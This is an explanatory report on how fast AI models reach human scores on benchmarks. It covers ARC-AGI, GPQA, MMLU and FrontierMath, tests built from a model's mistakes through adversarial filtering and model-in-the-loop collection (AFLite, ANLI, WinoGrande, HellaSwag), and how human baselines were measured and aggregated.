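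*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small games whose rules the player must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, adjusted the games' difficulty by testing them extensively with people. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the AI scores also depend on how efficiently the systems play compared with people.

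In July 2026 the foundation verified a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the first score as the fair comparison between models. The 37-point difference came from the harness, and a chart could show either score for the same day.

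### GPQA and MMLU

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its builders used people's performance to set the difficulty. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that skilled non-experts with full use of the web spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

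GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in late 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on the institute's podcast that models saturated it in the winter of 2025, two years later. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had raised scores sharply without saturating GPQA, though it completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks that were supposed to be hard. Burnham credits the effort that went into checking each question with making GPQA last. Models must have passed the expert score of 74% well before they saturated the benchmark, so GPQA remained useful after they had overtaken experts.

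MMLU had no comparable screen. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate entrance exams. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted subjects that people have to study, but they used the questions largely as they found them, at levels from elementary to professional. The best system initially scored 48.9%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for experts and 34.5% for crowdworkers without special training. By the crowdworker standard, models had passed the human level before MMLU was published.

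Models took much longer to reach the experts' score. Ghosh estimates that it took about four years, and Phan and colleagues reported scores above 90% in January 2025. By Ghosh's estimate, models gained about 0.55 logits a year, or 0.65 after correcting for guessing, which is close to the pace on ImageNet. The wide range of difficulty probably contributed to the longer time, since a model that has mastered the school-level questions may still be far from answering the professional ones.

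### Do tests aimed at models fall sooner?

The table groups the benchmarks by what their builders checked the items against. FrontierMath is under people because its target was the work of professional mathematicians, although Epoch also thought that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for a long time. A dash means the accounts above give no human score for that benchmark.

| Difficulty set against | Benchmark | Starting score | Human baseline | Time to baseline, or later score |
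|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | GLUE (2018) | 66.5 | 87.1 | just over 1 year |
| | MMLU (2020) | 48.9% | 89.8% (experts, estimated) | about 4 years |
| Models | Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 8.0% | – | no crossing time |
| People | GPQA (2023) | 39% | 74% (experts, corrected) | saturated after about 2 years |
| | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (2024) | 2% | – | 24.8% by September 2025 |
| | FrontierMath, Tier 4 (2025) | about 5% | – | 97.6% after 14 months |
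| Both | SuperGLUE (2019) | 71.5 | 89.8 | 1 to 2 years |
| | BIG-Bench Hard (2022) | below people on all 23 tasks | average rater | above 90% by early 2025 |
| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 17.0% (2020 winner) | – | 56.0% in 2024, 97.5% by July 2026 |
| | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3.0% | 60% (average person) | 95.0% after about 16 months |
| | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | below 1% | 100% | 62.7% after about 6 months |

If setting difficulty against current models keeps tests easy, AI should beat the tests in the "models" and "both" groups sooner than the rest. SuperGLUE and BIG-Bench Hard fit this prediction when compared with MMLU. But AI beat GLUE, which nobody had screened against a model, at least as fast as SuperGLUE. ARC-AGI-1 was designed to be hard for AI, and the winning competition scores took four years to rise from 17% to 56%. Tier 4 was built around the work of research mathematicians, and scores on it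 rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months.

Tests built to be "hard for current models" can vary widely in difficulty. SuperGLUE's builders kept tasks on which BERT was already most of the way to the human score, while o3 could do almost none of ARC-AGI-2. In the worked model, the first kind of test has a short crossing time and the second a long one.

A benchmark's year of publication predicts how fast scores rise better than its difficulty target does, at least among recent benchmarks. The clearest comparison is between the first two versions of ARC-AGI, which share a format and a difficulty target. Winning scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by about 0.46 logits a year between 2020 and 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% to 95.0% in about 16 months. Logits are unreliable near 0% and 100%, but the rise from 10% to 90% alone is 4.4 logits, which works out to at least 3.3 logits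 a year, about seven times the ARC-AGI-1 rate.

Several things besides better models could have contributed. The ARC-AGI-1 winners worked under the competition's computing limits, which don't apply to commercial models. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Developers also had years to learn from the first version, and interest in the benchmark had grown. Even so, the change is much larger than any effect of item difficulty in the worked model, where making all the items equally hard shortened the climb from 10% to 90% by about a third.

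Starting scores in the table have fallen over time, which counts against the design explanation. GLUE and SuperGLUE started at around 70, MMLU at 49% and GPQA at 39%, while the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI tests of 2024 to 2026 all started at 5% or less. If progress were steady, tests with lower starting scores should last longer, but most of the recent ones didn't. High starting scores may help explain why models reached human scores on language benchmarks so quickly in 2018 and 2019, but they can't explain the rapid gains of 2025 and 2026.

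The builders' forecasts also suggest that they weren't deliberately aiming just above current models, since quick success surprised them. Wang and colleagues thought the gaps on SuperGLUE would be challenging to close, and FrontierMath's contributors expected scores to stay below 5% for years. On Epoch's podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said he had planned MirrorCode to be very hard, but AI systems could already do many of the early tasks before its release. The benchmark requires systems to recreate existing programs without seeing their code. By contrast, Phan and colleagues considered it plausible in early 2025 that models would exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year.

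These eleven tests are all famous, though, and people choose which tests to make famous. Forecasts can also be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the test. An author may think a problem needs deep insight when a model can find an easier solution.

### Fast rises from near zero

Low starting scores are partly a result of how the questions were selected. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero on Humanity's Last Exam are not strong evidence of progress, and the ARC-AGI-2 team doesn't usually treat scores below 5% as meaningful. A move from 1% to 4% on such tests may reflect only luck or a few odd items.

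Discarding the questions that current models can answer can also make scores rise quickly afterwards. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty halves the number of questions. Half of the remaining questions are then within one unit of the models' ability, whatever that ability is. If models gain one unit a year and solve each question as soon as they reach its difficulty, their score rises from 0% to 50% in the first year, even though their ability is improving at a constant rate. A builder who made a new test this way every year would get the same jump each time.

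But under these assumptions the climb soon slows, with models reaching 75% after two years and 97.6% only after more than five. Tier 4 scores instead rose faster over time, taking ten months to go from about 5% to 48% and about four more to reach 97.6%. Corrections to the problems and differences in computing power make the exact shape of this rise uncertain, and the accounts of Tier 4 don't describe screening its problems against models. Still, just choosing problems slightly beyond current models would not easily produce such a fast rise from near zero to nearly 100%.

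A single trick can also cause a sudden rise in scores. One of GLUE's nine tasks was to identify which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and for a long time many teams just submitted the most common answer. Wang and colleagues report that within a few months, researchers raised the best score to 90.4% by generating extra training examples with simple rules. People scored about 96%. Systems had become much better at that task, but the rise is weak evidence that they had improved at language in general.

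A rise from 3% to 95% shows that models can now solve nearly all of a set of problems they recently mostly failed. It doesn't show that they became thirty times more capable, or that they lacked the ability at the start. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the software around one model closed most of the remaining gap.

### The end of the usual recipe

Most of the benchmarks in the table have a similar format, despite their different difficulty targets. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual format for a reasoning benchmark as a set of tasks that are text-only, are easy to grade, take human experts a few hours, and are still done better by those experts than by AI. GPQA is the typical example. Epoch now considers this format obsolete, and tasks that meet all four conditions have become very hard to find.

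Epoch suggests giving up at least one of them. Tasks that aren't text-only can still be cheap. At a staff retreat, the team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people could apparently do the task in well under half an hour. Longer tasks are another option, although one existing type may not stay hard for long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on a benchmark that requires keeping track of a large amount of text, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

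Builders could also accept answers that only people can judge. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch proposes similar tests in law, science and fiction, where people already judge one another's work. Grading these tests would be slower and more expensive than comparing answers with a key.

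Dropping the fourth condition, that experts do better than AI, changes what a benchmark can measure. Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. The human score starts at zero, so the crossing time is how long a model needs to solve its first problem. Other new benchmarks measure how much faster an AI system can make a piece of software, so they have no maximum score. They can still show progress after models overtake people, but they can't extend a chart of how long AI takes to reach the human level.

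## Experiments on tests built from a model's mistakes

The eleven benchmarks above differ in subject, format and year as well as difficulty target, so comparing their histories can't isolate the effect of aiming a test at current models. Experiments come closer by giving the same models both an existing test and a version with only the items that are hard for one chosen model. Since the models and the task stay the same, the selection must account for most of the difference in scores.

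The chosen model is called the adversary model. In adversarial filtering, an algorithm goes through an existing pool of items and removes those the adversary model can easily answer. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items while the model answers them, and the builders keep the ones it gets wrong.

### Filtering out the easy items

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, used it to build a benchmark of everyday reasoning. In one item, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school, and the system has to choose the name. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, mostly in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. About 53,000 passed a check by other crowdworkers. The filter then worked as follows:

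1. Train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and discard those questions.
2. Use RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers that represents the sentence.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and test each one on the rest.
4. For every question, work out the share of predictions that were right. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, as long as the share is at least 75%.
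5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a pass removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 are left.

The final benchmark had 12,282 questions. Many of the removed questions contained patterns that a person would hardly notice. In one pair, a monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. A system can answer both by matching the positive word to the toy he likes, without understanding anything else about the scene.

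*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gave the method the formal goal of minimizing a dataset's representation bias, defined as the best accuracy that simple classifiers can reach on unseen items using only the adversary's numbers. An ideal filter would search all subsets of at least n items for the one with the lowest bias, but there are far too many to check. Because the bias equals the average of the items' shares from step 4, AFLite instead removes the most predictable items and then measures again.

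They also applied the filter to SNLI, a test in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each model, trained separately on each version. ESIM is an older type of neural network.

| Filtered against | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 88.7 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
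| ESIM | 61.5 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 54.2 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 51.9 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above the human score on the original test and 15.2 points below it on the version filtered against RoBERTa. A chart of when models reach the human score would show them past it on one version and far from it on the other. Filtering also left less training data, but that explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when the training data was randomly cut to the same size.

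Each model's score fell most when the filter switched to that model. When the filter changed from ESIM to BERT, BERT's score fell 12.9 points, while ESIM's and RoBERTa's fell about 7.5 each. When it changed from BERT to RoBERTa, RoBERTa's score fell 8.8 points, BERT's 4.8 and ESIM's 2.3.

Human accuracy fell by 10.3 points between the original and the hardest version. A builder who filtered a test but kept the old human baseline would overstate how far the models trailed humans.

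### Writing items to fool a model

Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, is the standard example of model-in-the-loop collection. It uses the same task as SNLI, with longer passages. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built it to last longer than GLUE. They gave crowdworkers a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked each sentence that had fooled the model, and a third settled any disagreement. Only sentences that passed this check could enter the test sets.

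In the first of three rounds, the adversary was a large version of BERT trained on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar test with more varied texts. For round 2, Nie and colleagues used several copies of RoBERTa, also trained on the round 1 items, and picked one at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 used RoBERTa again, also trained on the round 2 items, and added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides to those from Wikipedia.

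The BERT adversary scored 0% on the round 1 test because the test contained only examples it had got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

### Different without being better

Some of the gap between the adversary and the next model can appear even when the two are equally good. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and B misses 100 of the 200 questions that A misses, plus 100 others. On a test built from A's 200 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the test were built from B's errors instead, the scores would be reversed.

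Suppose that people score 90% on the test made of A's errors, and that the builder reports A's 0% as the starting score. B then closes more than half the gap to the human level, although it is no better than A. Model C, which is better than both, misses only 100 of the original 1,000 questions. A also missed 50 of those, so C scores 75% on the test. The chart shows a rise of 75 points, but 50 of them came from replacing A with a different model of the same ability.

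The size of the false rise depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If B missed 180 of the 200 questions A got wrong, it would score 10% on the test. If the two models' errors were unrelated, B would miss 40 and score 80%. A builder could avoid the problem by taking the starting score from a model that played no part in choosing the items.

The ANLI results reflect both the same effect and a real difference in ability. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, including all three ANLI rounds, and measured each model's accuracy in per cent.

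| Test | Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | none | 86.0 | 91.0 | 5.0 |
| ANLI round 1 | BERT | 57.4 | 73.8 | 16.4 |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3 | 48.9 | 0.6 |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5 | 44.4 | 0.9 |

RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the ordinary test. Its lead was three times as large in the round built from BERT's mistakes, but almost disappeared in the later rounds, which were built from RoBERTa's own mistakes. Every model scored low in those later rounds, which leaves less room for differences. But XLNet, a third model, still beat RoBERTa in them, scoring 50.7% and 48.3%, although it was slightly behind RoBERTa on MNLI.

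Training on similar items can also raise the same model's score. Adding the round 1 training items raised BERT's score on the round 1 test from 0% to 44.2%, while its score on MNLI stayed at about 86%. On the later rounds, models may have learned little about the task. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on the sentence to judge without the passage. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the version that was also given the passage.

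### Eighteen adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They used 18 language models, each as both an adversary and a test-taker. They chose four datasets not already built against a model: SNLI, MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They changed AFLite to learn only from the training items and then filter the test items by the same rule. The test-takers trained on unfiltered data, so only the test changed. The team averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

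Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of a model called DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give 33%. The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where models had scored lower before filtering. A few of the weakest models scored slightly higher as the adversary got stronger.

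By the arithmetic used for models A and B, this means the models made many of the same mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, a model that was right on 90% of MNLI would have stayed near 90% on the items another model found hard. Instead, every model missed at least 55% of them. The comparison is rough because AFLite doesn't select a model's exact errors. Most of the added difficulty therefore affected models in general, not just the adversary.

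But filtering did put the adversary at an extra disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues ranked the 18 models on a test filtered with one of them, that model usually placed several ranks lower than on the full test. No model rose in rank when it was the adversary, and the weakest could hardly fall because they were already at the bottom.

The ranking of the other models also changed depending on the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries changed it greatly. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the scores may be so close together that chance determines the order. On the hardest version of MNLI, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places.

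They also compared how often annotators agreed on the items the filter removed and the items it kept. Five crowdworkers had labelled each SNLI and MNLI test item, and the original builders kept only items on which at least three agreed. Agreement was high on the items the filter removed in its first pass, usually more than half the test. It was lower on the items the filter kept, and fell further as the adversary got stronger. Some of these items may be hard, some ambiguous and some wrongly labelled, but the study couldn't separate the three. On an ambiguous item, the official answer is just the majority's choice, so a model that misses it may not have made a mistake. This might also be why human accuracy fell on the filtered versions of SNLI.

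Phang and colleagues' results on tests written by people were similar but less conclusive. On ANLI's first round, about half the models did no better than guessing. On the second and third rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and RoBERTa, the adversary, scored well below it. AdversarialQA has the same format as SQuAD, and its writers worked against BiDAF, an older system, then BERT, then RoBERTa. Every model's scores dropped as the adversary got stronger, though almost all scores stayed above 20 on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for these datasets, so they drew no firm conclusion about the penalty on these tests.

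### How long these tests lasted

Of the four well-known adversarial tests below, only SWAG clearly fell quickly.

| Benchmark | Adversary | Best early score | Human baseline | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | simple models of style | 59% | 88% | over 86% the same year |
| HellaSwag (2019) | BERT | 47.3% | 95.6% | about human level by 2023 |
| WinoGrande (2019) | RoBERTa | 79.1% | 94.0% | 91.2% by early 2022, 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 |
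| ANLI, rounds 2 and 3 (2019) | RoBERTa | 50.7% and 48.3% | – | about 50% in 2021 |

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering. Its test gives a system a video caption and four possible endings, one of which is the real next caption, and the system picks which comes next. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. The filter repeatedly replaced wrong endings that were easy to detect with harder ones, judging difficulty with four simple models that used only features such as length and common words. BERT soon almost matched the human score on this test.

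*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) then explained why. Without the caption, BERT still chose the right ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% with it. Scrambling the words of each ending lowered its accuracy by less than ten points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on the unaltered test. BERT had mostly learned to tell human writing from the output of a weak language model. When the team filtered SWAG's machine-written endings again with BERT as the adversary, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because there weren't enough convincing wrong endings to choose from.

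HellaSwag used a better text generator, longer passages and BERT as the adversary. People also replaced wrong endings that sounded plausible, which raised human accuracy on items from video captions from 60% to 94%. BERT scored 47.3% on the finished test and was still the best model, so a model can still lead on a test that penalizes it as the adversary. The 2023 update of the Dynabench figure shows that models had caught up with people on HellaSwag, closing a gap of 3.2 logits in about four years or less.

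WinoGrande appeared two months after HellaSwag, from some of the same researchers. Models started only 1.4 logits below people, yet the gap lasted longer than HellaSwag's. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the top score as 91.2%, by UNICORN. *WinoWhat* (2025), which tests models on paraphrases of WinoGrande's sentences, lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2, a mid-sized model from 2024. None of these reached the human score of 94%, although newer models may have done so since. GLUE and SuperGLUE had starting gaps of a similar size, and models closed those in one to two years.

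Some of this comes from how researchers tested the models. GPT-4 saw only a few worked examples, whereas the original RoBERTa trained on 41,000 practice items. With 800 practice items, RoBERTa scored 59%. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated from this trend that about 118,000 would have brought it to the human level without any improvement to the model.

WinoGrande's survival doesn't prove that it measured common sense well. Its questions were paired so that a system relying on word association would get one right and the other wrong, but the filter often removed one question and kept its partner. This left about a third of the questions without a partner according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, or slightly more than half according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The latter also attributes UNICORN's score to something other than common sense, on which it reports little progress.

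ANLI also outlasted GLUE. In 2021, about two years after ANLI came out, Kiela and colleagues noted that GPT-3 scored barely above chance on it when given a few worked examples.

Among these tests, only SWAG fits the pattern of models quickly reaching human scores on tests built from a model's mistakes. SWAG's filter was weaker than the models that followed, and its wrong endings had a detectable style. How quickly models reached human scores seems to have depended more on how well the builders removed such cues than on whether they built the test against a model.

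### The dispute over adversarial tests

In 2021, Bowman and Dahl argued that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. If a test is built from the failures of an existing model (the adversary), a new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the adversary or just different ones, because the test has no items that would reveal the new errors. A researcher could exploit this by training a model on text the adversary had never seen. Bowman and Dahl add that any imperfect model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own errors, and nobody would take that score as a fair measure of its ability.

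Their other objection is that the filter removes items testing any skill the adversary has mastered, such as handling negation, even when the task requires that skill. A later model could then lack the skill without scoring lower. There is a hint of this in ANLI. Numbers and dates featured in 38% of the round 1 items that Nie and colleagues examined, but in at most 17% of those from round 3, when the adversary had already trained on the earlier rounds. The round 3 passages were also more varied, so the adversary's progress may not be the only reason for the drop.

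Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary benchmarks with better items, more careful labels and larger test sets. They do see a role for occasional contests that compare how hard several systems are to fool.

Phang and colleagues, including Bowman, found evidence for the first objection in the adversary's extra penalty and the unstable rankings. But if filtering mainly rewarded models for being different from the adversary, the other models should have done well on the filtered tests, and they didn't.

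In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues responded to such concerns. They conceded that a dataset can depend too heavily on the model it was written to fool, and proposed using several models with different designs at once, as they had begun to do with two models in a fourth round of ANLI. They also accepted that no set of current models can represent future ones, but thought that models were by then good enough to approximate them reasonably well together. To keep checking old skills, they recommended testing every model on all earlier rounds and on good conventional tests, perhaps giving older rounds less weight.

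Human checks have the clearest support of any part of this defence. When an expert examined 500 items from each ANLI round, only 3–4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label. AFLite has no such step after filtering, and it tends to keep the items people disagree about. The checks add to the cost, which Kiela and colleagues put at about $1.00 per ANLI item, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They hoped adversarial tests would last long enough to justify the extra cost.

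Their main answer was to keep changing the test, adding a new round whenever models catch up. They compared this to the yearly machine translation contests, where everyone accepts that scores from different years aren't comparable. That may be a good way to find weaknesses, but it leaves no fixed test for measuring a crossing time. Researchers can instead track how often people fool the current model. In ANLI, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, and to 6.9% on the Wikipedia passages in round 3. The drop indicates progress only if the writers and passages stay comparable, but writers in the later rounds had more attempts and higher pay.

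### Repeated rounds and newer models

Most studies of repeated rounds have examined whether the items are good training material, not whether they make a fair test. Phang and colleagues summarise two from 2021. Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial items improved scores on other adversarial tests but lowered them on tests from unfamiliar sources, while Wallace and colleagues found better performance after many rounds. Kiela and colleagues report four rounds of collecting hateful and harmless messages that fooled a hate speech detector. The detectors from later rounds were the most accurate on messages from every round. The last one also scored 94% on diagnostic tests that weren't part of these rounds, so the gain extended beyond the kind of item people had written to fool the model.

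The models in all these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Phang and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and left out text generators such as GPT-3. The models had also trained on thousands of practice items, which is now unusual. The statistical effect of selection still applies to any model whose errors are used to choose a test's items.

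Humanity's Last Exam and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, both from 2025, still used particular models to set their difficulty, so those models' low starting scores partly reflect the selection. The size of this effect depends on how many of those models' errors newer models share. If they share most of them, as in Phang and colleagues' experiments, selection explains little of the first rise in scores. Researchers could test this directly by building a second version of one of these benchmarks against different models and seeing how much the starting scores change.

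## How human scores were measured, and what changes when they are measured again

Choosing test items that a model gets wrong lowers the score at which models start. When models reach the human score depends just as much on how high that score is. The human score comes from a particular group with a certain amount of practice, time and pay, and from a rule for combining their answers, so it isn't a fact about people in general.

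### How GLUE got its human score

When GLUE came out in 2018, human scores existed for only some of its nine tasks, and researchers had collected them in different ways. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured all nine with one procedure:

1. They hired crowdworkers, who read short instructions and answered 20 practice items for a task. Workers could check the right answers, and those who got less than 65% could not continue.
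2. They drew 500 random items from each task's test set, or 145 for the smallest task.
3. Five different workers answered each item, for an average of $17 an hour.
4. They took the most common of the five answers as the human answer and scored it as if a system had submitted it.

The human score was 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for the best system on 24 May 2019. Nangia and Bowman called it a conservative estimate. On CoLA, a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3.

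Using the linguists' score would raise the GLUE average by only half a point, to 87.6. Wang and colleagues report that the best system's score was 88.4 in early July 2019, so models would have passed this higher baseline too, at most a few weeks after they passed the original one.

The workers also had far less practice than the models. One GLUE task is to spot duplicate questions from the website Quora. BERT trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers saw 20 examples. BERT got 89.3% right and the workers 80.4%. When Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on 1,000 pairs, it got 77.8%. With at most 500 examples per task, BERT averaged 68.5 across GLUE, almost 19 points below people. It's debatable whether this comparison is fairer, since the workers had been reading English for most of their lives and BERT had also learned from a large amount of text beforehand.

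That difference in the amount of practice has since shrunk. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 at most five worked examples per subject and noted that this is closer to how people take tests.

### Small samples, low pay and wrong labels

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced where the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD came from. By then, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's public leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's.

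On seven of SuperGLUE's ten tasks (counting two diagnostic sets), people answered only a sample of the items that models answered. The smallest share was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. People answered 100 of its 3,245 test items, or 3%, and scored 89.0. The best system scored 92.4. With only 100 items, sampling error alone could shift the human score by about six points either way, so the sample is too small to establish that the system was better than people.

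Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading test, to $23.75 on the tasks SuperGLUE's own team measured. For MultiRC, another reading test, Declerck and colleagues found no record of pay. They suspect low pay reduced human scores, but they did not test this by paying people more.

The builders of SQuAD 1.1 paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to answer five questions in two minutes. They calculated the human score by comparing one worker's answer to each question with the other workers' answers. Exact matching counts a human error when two people understand a passage but highlight slightly different words, such as "John Elway" and "quarterback John Elway". The best systems were 8.3 points ahead of the human score, but Declerck and colleagues think this procedure probably underestimated people.

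For SQuAD 2.0, workers had a minute per question and were paid $10.50 an hour. The builders collected almost five answers per question and used the most common one as the human answer. The best systems beat the human score by 4.1 points, about half their lead on the earlier version of SQuAD. Because the two tests contain different questions, the better procedure may explain only part of the difference.

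Some choices raised the human score instead. Wang and colleagues, who measured human scores on six of the SuperGLUE tasks themselves, kept only workers who did at least as well as the median during training. Five of these workers then voted on each item. On COPA, where the task is to pick the more likely cause or effect of an event, they scored 100 out of 100, which a model can match but not beat.

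Errors in the official answers also lower human scores. On MultiRC, where the best system scored 7.8 points higher than people, one question is about what causes a moving object to change its motion. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong, so a careful reader would get at least one of them wrong. A system trained on thousands of items from the same source might learn some of the patterns behind such mistakes, but people have no chance to learn them.

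Declerck and colleagues also tested people on six items from WiC, a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. WiC's builders had reported human accuracy of 80%. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants answered the six items, and on three of them most participants disagreed with the official answer. One official answer is that "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered that item said the meanings were different. Overall, 52% of the participants' answers matched the official ones, barely better than guessing. Six items are too few to correct the 80% figure, especially if the team picked ones that looked doubtful.

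Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They added that, without better measurements, nobody could claim people were still ahead either.

### Averages, votes and panels

The human score depends on how the builders combine people's answers, even when the answers themselves stay the same. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any item, independently of everyone else.

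| Rule for the human score | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| Average of individuals | 60% |
| Majority vote of five people | 68% |
| Better of two people's attempts | 84% |
| Solved if at least two of ten people solve it | almost 100% |

Real people tend to find the same items hard, so the actual differences are smaller, though they can still be large. Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores to place people and models on one scale. For ARC-AGI-1 they list two scores, an average of 77% for crowdworkers and 98% for a panel that got credit for a task only if at least two participants solved it.

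A majority vote helps only when people are right more often than wrong. If each person had a 40% chance of being right, a vote of five would lower the score to 32%. This can happen when questions are misleading or labels are wrong. On the six WiC items, a vote of the Copenhagen participants would have scored 50%.

Disagreement between people also lets a model outscore every one of them without understanding the material better. Suppose each item is a sentence with two possible readings. On every sentence, 80% of people choose the common reading and 20% choose the other. The official label is whichever reading at least three of five annotators chose.

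- The official label is the common reading on about 94% of sentences.
- A model that always gives the common reading therefore scores 94%.
- A new person gives the common reading 80% of the time, and matches the label on 77% of sentences.
- A new panel of five, deciding by majority vote, matches it on 89%.

The model beats the individual and the panel only because it is more consistent. On items like these, part of a "superhuman" score comes from the model not having the variation found between people.

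Something similar seems to have happened on GLUE. BERT scored higher than people on three of the nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman then rescored BERT and people on only the items on which all five workers had agreed. On the Quora task, BERT's lead in accuracy fell from 8.9 points to 3.1. On the other two, which involve recognising paraphrases and finding answers in a text, BERT lost its lead and trailed by about a point. Over all nine tasks, people scored 93.7 on the unanimous items and BERT scored 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

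This comparison favours people, because their agreement determined which items stayed. But BERT's lead was concentrated on the items that divided people. Nangia and Bowman thought imprecise instructions partly explained this. They found it hard to write short instructions that matched the Quora task's labels, whereas BERT could learn the labelling habits from its training pairs.

If the human score on GLUE had been 93.7, models would have passed it about eight months later than they passed 87.1, assuming scores kept rising at the same rate. A score of 93.7 is probably an upper limit for people, since even careful people would sometimes disagree with the key on ambiguous items. Those items might also have slowed models down near the top. But a delay of eight months would still leave GLUE's crossing time at about two years, well below ImageNet's five or six.

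### Four tests with more than one human score

The choice of human baseline matters much more on some other tests. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, since an earlier model may have reached the human score. Percentages are accuracy, except on Switchboard, where they are word error rates.

| Test | Human score | Who set it | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | 34.5% | crowdworkers | before publication |
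| | 89.8% | experts, estimated | by September 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | 21.9% | PhD-level people from other fields | by publication |
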